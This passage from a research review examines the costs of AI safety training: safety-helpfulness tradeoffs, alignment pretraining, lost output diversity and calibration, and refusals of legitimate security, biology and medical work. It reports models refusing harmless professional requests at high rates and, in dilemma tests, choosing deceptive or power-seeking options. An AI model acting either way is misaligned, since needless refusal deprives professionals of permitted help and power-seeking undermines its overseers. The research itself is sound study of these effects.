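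Xie and colleagues found the same problem with very little training. Ten examples were enough to raise s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the model had originally answered every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, and after training it answered only 30% to 52%. Teaching the model when not to refuse was harder than teaching it to refuse. Even after training on all 959 examples from R1-ACT, which include harmless requests, it answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

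### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also start earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model's data included synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers tested the models on dilemmas with two options, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

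After identical post-training, average scores on seven capability tests were 49% for the ordinary model and 45% for the one with added documents. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave 47%. The average drop was small, but it varied by test. Late insertion lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53% to 47%. Each model took about 20,000 hours of H100 time, and the team could not afford repeat runs to measure how much identical runs differ, so differences of two to four points could be partly noise.

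*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise reports minimal losses and some gains, and attributes them to the quality of the synthetic text. With ordinary sampling, models trained on the safety data early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests. These results suggest that alignment does not inherently make a model less useful. But the dilemmas in *Alignment Pretraining* test whether a model prefers deception or power-seeking, not whether it withholds dangerous chemistry information from a user. A method that addresses the first with little loss of capability may not help with the second.

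*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence of a persistent tradeoff in models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across all the training set-ups, safer agents were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (*R*² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once only moved the model to another point on the same line. Some of the example answers used better strategies, such as gathering information and offering the user clear options without acting. Training did not produce these strategies, which looks more like a failure of the method than an unavoidable conflict between safety and helpfulness.

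### Reasoning training can also undo alignment

Reasoning training also makes models less safe. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, it had already raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied this effect across several models and found that they became less helpful as well as less safe.

One study compared distilled reasoning models, which learn from a stronger model's written reasoning, with the chat models they came from. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, while s1.1-32B, the reasoning model made from it, refused 49%. Success at following exact instructions also fell, from 77% to 37%, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, fell from 67% to 44%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost much less. Its instruction-following fell from 90%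 to 77%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose by a point. The reasoning models often worked out what the user wanted but then overlooked a formatting rule. For example, one was told to end its response with an exact sentence and added a stray "the" to it.

So a good part of the damage may have little to do with safety. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples weakens skills and behaviors that those examples leave out. Training on mathematics makes refusals and formatting worse, and training on refusals makes mathematics worse. Jia and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in machine learning.

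Some of the "forgotten" ability remains, however. Zhao and colleagues took s1.1-32B's own reasoning, had OpenAI's GPT-4o condense it, and let the model answer from the summary. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 44% to 70%, above the original chat model's. GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes while summarizing, but a gain that large suggests the long reasoning itself was making the model's answers worse.

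A model's safety can also change without any change to its weights. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. On questions inviting deception, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused more harmful requests when they skipped the reasoning, but this usually made them less helpful.

### How much of this applies to frontier models

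Most of these experiments use small or mid-sized open models and add safety training as a separate, final step. A frontier lab is unlikely to lose 31 points this way, because it would see such a drop in its own tests before release and its training already has features that reduce the loss. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. A reasoning model answers safety-related prompts that include the relevant policy. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to give the same answers without it. The reasoning in the training data therefore comes from a model OpenAI chose, rather than from an outside dataset that may fit badly. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a bare refusal receives a low reward.

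Larger models may also lose less capability in safety training. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both s1.1 models, plain DirectRefusal training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the direction agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

The largest model in these experiments is the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which Sun and colleagues trained with SAVeR² on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That is reassuring, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and they report no scores alongside it for mathematics or coding, the skills that suffered most in smaller models.

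An OpenAI experiment comes closest to a controlled test at a frontier lab. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. One version learned to either comply or refuse, while the other learned "safe-completion", which means giving as much help as the policy allows. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to requests on topics related to illicit behaviour. They judged the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version more helpful 30% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. They rated the two about equally safe.

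The style of safety training clearly affects how much help a user gets from the same underlying model. For legitimate work, though, the benefit of safe-completion training was modest, with only small gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts in automated grading. The biggest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts, where a refusal with useful advice scores higher than a plain refusal. Some professionals may even get less help. OpenAI's o3, trained to comply or refuse, fully answered an ambiguous technical question about setting off fireworks. GPT-5, trained with safe-completion, withheld the numbers and referred the user to industry standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed pyrotechnician would probably have preferred o3's answer.

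Both of OpenAI's matched models had safety training, and Yuan and colleagues did not report the models' scores in mathematics, science or coding. The experiment therefore can't show how safety training affects capability compared with no safety training. Measuring that would require a third version, trained the same way but only to be helpful, and the usual capability tests on all three. None of the studies above makes that comparison for a frontier model, so they give no usable number for its alignment tax. The evidence is consistent with a loss of a point or two, or with no loss.

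## Effects on variety, calibration and creative work

The accuracy tests in these experiments compare one answer with one correct solution, so they would not detect a model that gives every novelist the same opening line, or one that is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. Post-training often causes both problems, which may matter more to a novelist or a pollster than a one-point drop in a mathematics score.

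### Why preference training narrows output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one at random. Preference training shifts probability toward answers that raters like, and raters tend to like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability.

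Leaving out a noise term, they model the reward for an answer *y* as

*r*(*y*) = *r*<sub>true</sub>(*y*) + *α* log *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y*).

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, *π*<sub>base</sub> is its probability in the base model, and *α* is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. They estimated *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight *β*. Among equally useful answers, the ideal result of training is then

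*π*<sub>trained</sub>(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y*)<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Because *α* is positive, *γ* is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the large ones at the expense of the small ones. In the hypothetical example below, five answers are equally good, *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, so *γ* is 3.

| Answer (invented example) | Probability before | Probability after |
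|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75.1% |
| B | 25% | 18.3% |
| C | 15% | 4.0% |
| D | 12% | 2.0% |
| E | 8% | 0.6% |

Training raises the chance that two users get the same answer from 27% to 60%. Someone who asks ten times can expect 2.4 different answers, down from about four. An accuracy test would not detect this, because all five answers are equally good.

### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

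In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, while the post-trained versions strongly favored 7.

Being predictable also hurts models in games. In hide-and-seek, the models played against a program that knew their probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. A player hiding at random would win about 85% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, and Meta's own post-trained version won 31.0%.

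West and Potts also ran poetry contests on four topics. Each contest had 15 short poems, five from the base model and five from each of two post-trained versions. Human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original in all four contests and as the most pleasant in none. Overall, they liked the base model's poems least, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Four topics is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation above, because the judges' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and not with originality (−0.08).

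However, preference training is not the only cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

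| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training began. Its fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models and probably taught it a narrow way of responding. Stock phrases can also come from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

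The training that reduces variety arguably also makes the models usable. Olmo 3's base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the Think and Instruct versions wrote about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero version lost no variety in fiction, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

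Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, the base model's answers varied partly because only 56% of them were right, compared with 93% for Think. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a Python coding test and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. Post-training therefore makes a model much better for someone who wants one good story, but worse for someone who wants fifty different ones.

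### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several companies' models restores less variety than a user might hope, because different models often give similar answers. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models, took 50 answers to each request from each model, and scored the similarity of answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

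These scores overstate how much the answers converge. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a length and a tone. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

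Their own test of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still found a lot of repetition. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues' main comparisons also include no base models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of similar pretraining text.

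### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B<sub>m</sub>*| / *N*) · |acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) − conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*)|,

where |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect.

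The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes poor calibration to scoring. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

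*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models, using the MMLU knowledge test and the probabilities the models assigned to each answer option. The "after" figures are for the post-trained model in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
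| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

After post-training, every model tested was more accurate but worse calibrated. The post-trained versions were still worse calibrated overall than the base versions when asked to state their confidence in words or percentages. As a result, more errors go unchecked when staff review only the low-confidence answers.

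In each family, the larger model had the smaller calibration error after training, so frontier models may be better calibrated than the models tested. Frontier models also reason before answering, which complicates the comparison. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when they answer mathematics problems immediately but become underconfident when they reason step by step. Reasoning models would therefore be somewhat miscalibrated even without alignment training.

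Another way to judge a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but this works badly if the model tends to repeat itself even when it is uncertain. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-14B answered 200 factual questions ten times each. The base version gave an average of 9.3 different answers per question, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. For 28.5% of the questions, the post-trained version gave ten similar answers. The test grouped answers by shared word pairs, so the counts partly reflect differences in wording, but a user who takes ten matching answers as strong evidence could easily be misled.

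### Which kinds of work suffer

The evidence of harm is strongest for simulated surveys. Researchers and marketers ask a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Republican without a degree, repeat this for many personas, and add up the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Real people who share a persona's age, party and income would disagree far more often.

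*SimBench* (2025) compares how well base models and their post-trained versions simulate human behavior. Post-training improved the simulation by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. *Beyond Averages* (2026) likewise reports that models reproduce average purchasing patterns reasonably well but don't capture how much buyers vary, especially the unusual ones.

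Current frontier models predict how people's survey answers are distributed better than smaller models do, but their accuracy is still limited. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to predict the percentage of people choosing each option, then calculated how many real respondents would be needed for an equally good estimate. On 961 older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2 matched 23 respondents, GPT-6 Astra matched 21, and open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters matched 6 to 8. On new polls, the best model matched 49. Frontier models therefore keep a clear advantage on this task despite their post-training, although the study did not test base versions, which might have done better still.

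Adding other companies' models barely helped. All 16 together were equivalent to 25 respondents on the older surveys, because they made mostly the same errors. Sending requests to a second company's model can recover most of the work lost to refusals, but it can do little about mistakes that both companies' models make.

Experiments have shown that repetition in synthetic data, meaning examples written by models to train other models, does harm. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the researchers requested problems one at a time, but rose to 36.1% when they requested five at a time, along with their probabilities. They did not have a base model write the problems, so how much of the harm comes from post-training is still unknown.

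Fiction with unpleasant characters is a more doubtful case. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 models play 800 characters, and an AI grader deducted points whenever a model broke character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed heroes, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene between two scheming monarchs, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the manipulation with a shouting match. Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the drop in scores, and point out that Claude models ranked much lower on villains than on general chat.

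Yi and colleagues' own figures fit that explanation poorly. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 points between flawed heroes and egoists, close to the average of 0.43, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell by 0.65. The grader also deducted slightly more on average for the trait "loyal" in moral paragons (3.43) than for "cruel" in villains (3.33). Schemers may be harder to write than honest people. A proper test would give one model the same characters before and after safety training. Yi and colleagues did not do this, so the loss is plausible but unproven.

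The same goes for brainstorming and forecasting. Karouzos and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas, but the experiment tested a product, not the effect of its post-training. Poor calibration would clearly hurt forecasting, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces a calibration benchmark based on prediction markets. Neither that benchmark nor the calibration studies above compare a model's forecasts before and after post-training.

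### General post-training or safety training

Most of these losses seem to come from turning a base model into an assistant, whether or not the developer also teaches it to refuse. Jang and colleagues asked models to draw answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and scored how far the results missed the target, with 0 a perfect match and 1 the maximum error. Mistral-7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after instruction training, although its developer describes only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. The error of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.20 to 0.54 after instruction training, but a version given trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly for coding, stayed at 0.17. So extra training doesn't cause the problem in itself, and preference training isn't the only cause.

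None of these experiments varied the amount of safety data. But the raters' preference for typical text appeared in ratings of helpfulness, which any developer of an assistant would want to use. A model trained only to be helpful would therefore probably be about as repetitive and overconfident as one that also had safety training. Compared with that fairer baseline, safety training probably accounts for little of the loss in variety or calibration. Of the effects covered here, it is the main suspected cause only of models' weaker portrayal of villains.

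### Remedies

The simplest remedy, raising the temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more likely), often isn't enough. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o favored a single option so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that output stayed narrow at high temperatures, and that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's narrow it further.

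Asking for several answers at once works better. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for five responses with a probability for each. After preference training, a 70-billion-parameter model kept 24% of the base model's variety in poems with ordinary prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling. The probabilities may add little, though. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the prompt just asked for five jokes, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that the method does about as well as asking for all the answers together.

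Asking a model directly for a survey's percentages works better than having it simulate people one by one, and cut GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.22 in Jang and colleagues' test. Real data helps even more. When Bang and colleagues put the results for half of a survey's questions into the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for the other half went from being worth 31 respondents to about 50.

Rewording a creative request has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Developers can go further by changing the training, as *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) propose, but customers of a closed model can't.

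A simple change to the prompt can also partly correct overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave lower confidence ratings to an answer when it appeared in the user's message instead of their own. Presenting the answer that way before asking for a rating lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. For forecasts, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small separate program, trained on past outcomes and human predictions, that corrects a model's probabilities. It generally made the forecasts more accurate and better calibrated, and it works with any model that can output a probability, including closed ones.

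## Refusals of legitimate professional requests

A user can still get some use from a repetitive or overconfident answer, but not from a refusal. Most measurements of refusals in legitimate work come from security and biology, where people who prevent harm ask much the same questions as those who cause it.

### Requests from a cyber defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

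Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%), which means removing weaknesses in how a computer is set up. Malware analysis came next (34.3%), followed by vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). The models refused no requests for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

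Students got more refusals when they said they had permission. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, the defending team or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request looked risky, so Campbell and colleagues had these prompts rewritten without the mention and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the mention itself caused much of the increase. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them too.

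These comparisons use small samples. The published percentages imply that only about 140 prompts mentioned permission, so removing the mention prevented about eleven refusals. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of permission, seems to come from about ten prompts.

To find what triggers refusals, the team converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then trained a program to predict refusals and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The program reached 0.827 using embeddings, but only 0.572 using the attack-related words and claims of permission. Refused prompts also clustered together, with an average of 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbors also refused,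 compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's closeness in meaning to harmful requests, rather than to particular words or to the user's intent. The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the eleven words, so a program that looks for them can't distinguish among the other 95%. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary. The analysis shows that refusals depend on the subject, but it doesn't rule out that other words trigger them.

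The rates are out of date because all three models are from 2024. Each test was a single question, with no chance to clarify. The team also did not grade the models' answers, so a vague and useless answer could count as help.

The method of counting refusals is another weakness. The team searched the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful malware analysis might also contain. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and found refusals in 35% of them, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. Based on the agreement figures, about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, and the search missed about five real ones.

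Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but the overall rate may not be one. The search flagged only 12.2% of all answers, so a sample with 50% flagged can't have been representative. If the team drew half the sample from flagged answers and half from the rest, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel, and the true overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable, especially the one for malware analysis.

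### Security tests from 2026

Newer models still refuse some harmless security work, at rates that vary widely. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from US companies on 20 hacking exercises. The exercises used dummy servers, each under the address of a real government, healthcare, energy or transport website. The last column below is a model's success rate on the exercises multiplied by the share it did not refuse, which is (1 − *r*)*a* in the break-even formula for a user with no fallback.

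| Model | Refused | Useful success |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia) | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 13% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 85% | 13% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex (OpenAI) | 100% | 0% |

Nvidia's model refused least but was nearly useless, because it rarely completed the exercises. Google's two models differed by 57 points, so a security engineer can't predict how a model will behave from which company made it.

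These refusals are understandable because, judging by the address alone, the user was asking the model to break into a hospital or a power company. Jones and colleagues argue that a model should check what it is connected to before deciding whether to refuse. In another part of their benchmark, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of tasks, so the rates near 100% apply to this set-up and not to security work in general.

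Models also cannot verify that a user has permission, a problem that better judgment alone won't solve. When a user claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked for a test of the site's login page, Anthropic's coding tool declined because it had no way to check the claim, which an attacker could also make. If models refuse whenever they can't confirm permission, they become useless to most professional testers, but if they accept every claim, the refusals protect nobody. Companies can partly solve this by verifying customers in advance.

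False refusals aren't clearly becoming less common. In cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Biology

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested 52 models from ten developers. Specialists wrote 144 questions that a model should answer and 398 that it should refuse for general users, and the researchers asked each model every question ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The clear exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 23.7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 21.3%. Anthropic's other heavily safeguarded models refused between 10.6% and 13.7%.

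Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly refused questions close to dangerous subjects, such as requests for general or widely known facts about virology and bioweapons. These refusals would seldom affect a botanist but could affect a virologist every day.

Models refuse requests for practical help more often than they refuse questions. Weidener and colleagues asked Claude models for help with protein design. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of their harmless prompts, which concerned ordinary human proteins that drug researchers study, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. The refusal rate depended as much on the task as on the model. Across four Claude models, it was 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% for designing an enzyme.

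| Model | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless protein-design requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.7% | 96.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 21.3% | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 2–5% | 80.2%, later 68.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | about 2% or less | 67.2%, later 52.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | about 2% or less | 45.5%, later 73.5% | 3.8% |
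| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | about 2% or less | 9–10% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | about 2% or less | under 30% | 91.5% |

The first two columns come from Marshall and colleagues and the last from Weidener and colleagues. Where the table gives two figures, the second comes from a repeat test in July 2026, a few weeks after the first. The rates for three of the four retested models had changed by 12 to 28 points on the dangerous questions, so any of the rates in the table can go out of date within weeks.

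The Kimi figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that answers most dangerous questions is unlikely to refuse nine in ten harmless ones on its own. Weidener and colleagues reached many of the models through intermediary services and counted requests blocked by a service's filter as refusals, which may explain the result. Until someone repeats the test, the 91.5% refusal rate is weak evidence about Kimi itself.

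GPT-5.5's results also differ between the tests, but a third benchmark supports the higher figure. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) uses 61 routine tasks from published research, most of them with data files to analyze. In one, the model had to propose small proteins that would bind a cobra toxin, a task similar to the first steps in developing an antivenom. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined another 4%, although it answers nearly every short question about biology.

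Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks with a real hazard hidden in them, usually in an attached file. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91), which suggests that most refusals respond to the wording of a request. A word like "toxin" in an antivenom project is enough to trigger a filter, but the same filter does not check the protein sequence in another project's data. The routine tasks are not all perfectly safe, however, and Wintermute and colleagues describe them as a measure of strictness without saying how many a model should refuse.

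### Medicine, law and chemistry

Doctors probably get far fewer refusals than virologists. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, reports that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals came mainly in Swahili and Zulu. The count covers only flat refusals with no useful information, so it misses answers that hedge or tell the user to see a doctor. The test also included no Claude models. This omission matters because a filter meant for biological weapons can also block many ordinary medical questions, and Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of medical licensing questions.

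The closest evidence for law concerns requests for help getting around rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests involving rules that were deeply unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. Across 14,650 responses, the models refused 75.4% of the time. They discussed the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help. A lawyer or tenants' adviser might have good reason to make such requests. But drafting contracts and finding precedents rarely involve evading a rule, so the 75.4% rate is weak evidence about most legal work. A developer might also want its models to decline some of these requests, and those refusals wouldn't be over-refusals.

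None of these studies includes a comparable benchmark for chemistry. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and chemical weapons were among the subjects with the most such refusals. This rate is low, but it doesn't show how often the models refuse working chemists.

Anthropic's later reports likewise describe false refusals as rare in general use. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had very low rates on prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. These results are consistent with the biology benchmarks because the two kinds of test sample different requests. Technical biology questions, such as those about enzyme design, make up nearly all of a biosecurity benchmark but little of a company's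 broad test. The most relevant rate for a practitioner is from the test that most resembles their own work, even if it was measured on an older model.

### Whether frontier labs are the heavily aligned ones

It is only partly true that frontier labs align their models heavily while other developers offer less restricted ones. The pattern is clearest in dangerous biology. The strictest open-weight model that Marshall and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, while eight Claude configurations refused more than 90%.

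Refusals of harmless biology requests varied much more by developer than by region. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, frontier models from Google and xAI, refused about as rarely as many open-weight models did. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between US and Asian models, although with only six Asian models they could have missed a moderate difference. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, they estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6 to 78). Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of policy reason, so much of the difference may come from Anthropic's filters rather than the models' training.

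Refusal rates vary even among one company's models. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% of the dangerous questions and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41.1%, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12%, and the first tests of the Gemini 3 generation found rates of 45% to 54%. Rates also vary widely on other subjects. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests to help shift power, found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2% across 24 US and Chinese models.

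Chinese developers also restrict their models, but in different areas. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, has examined two of their open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

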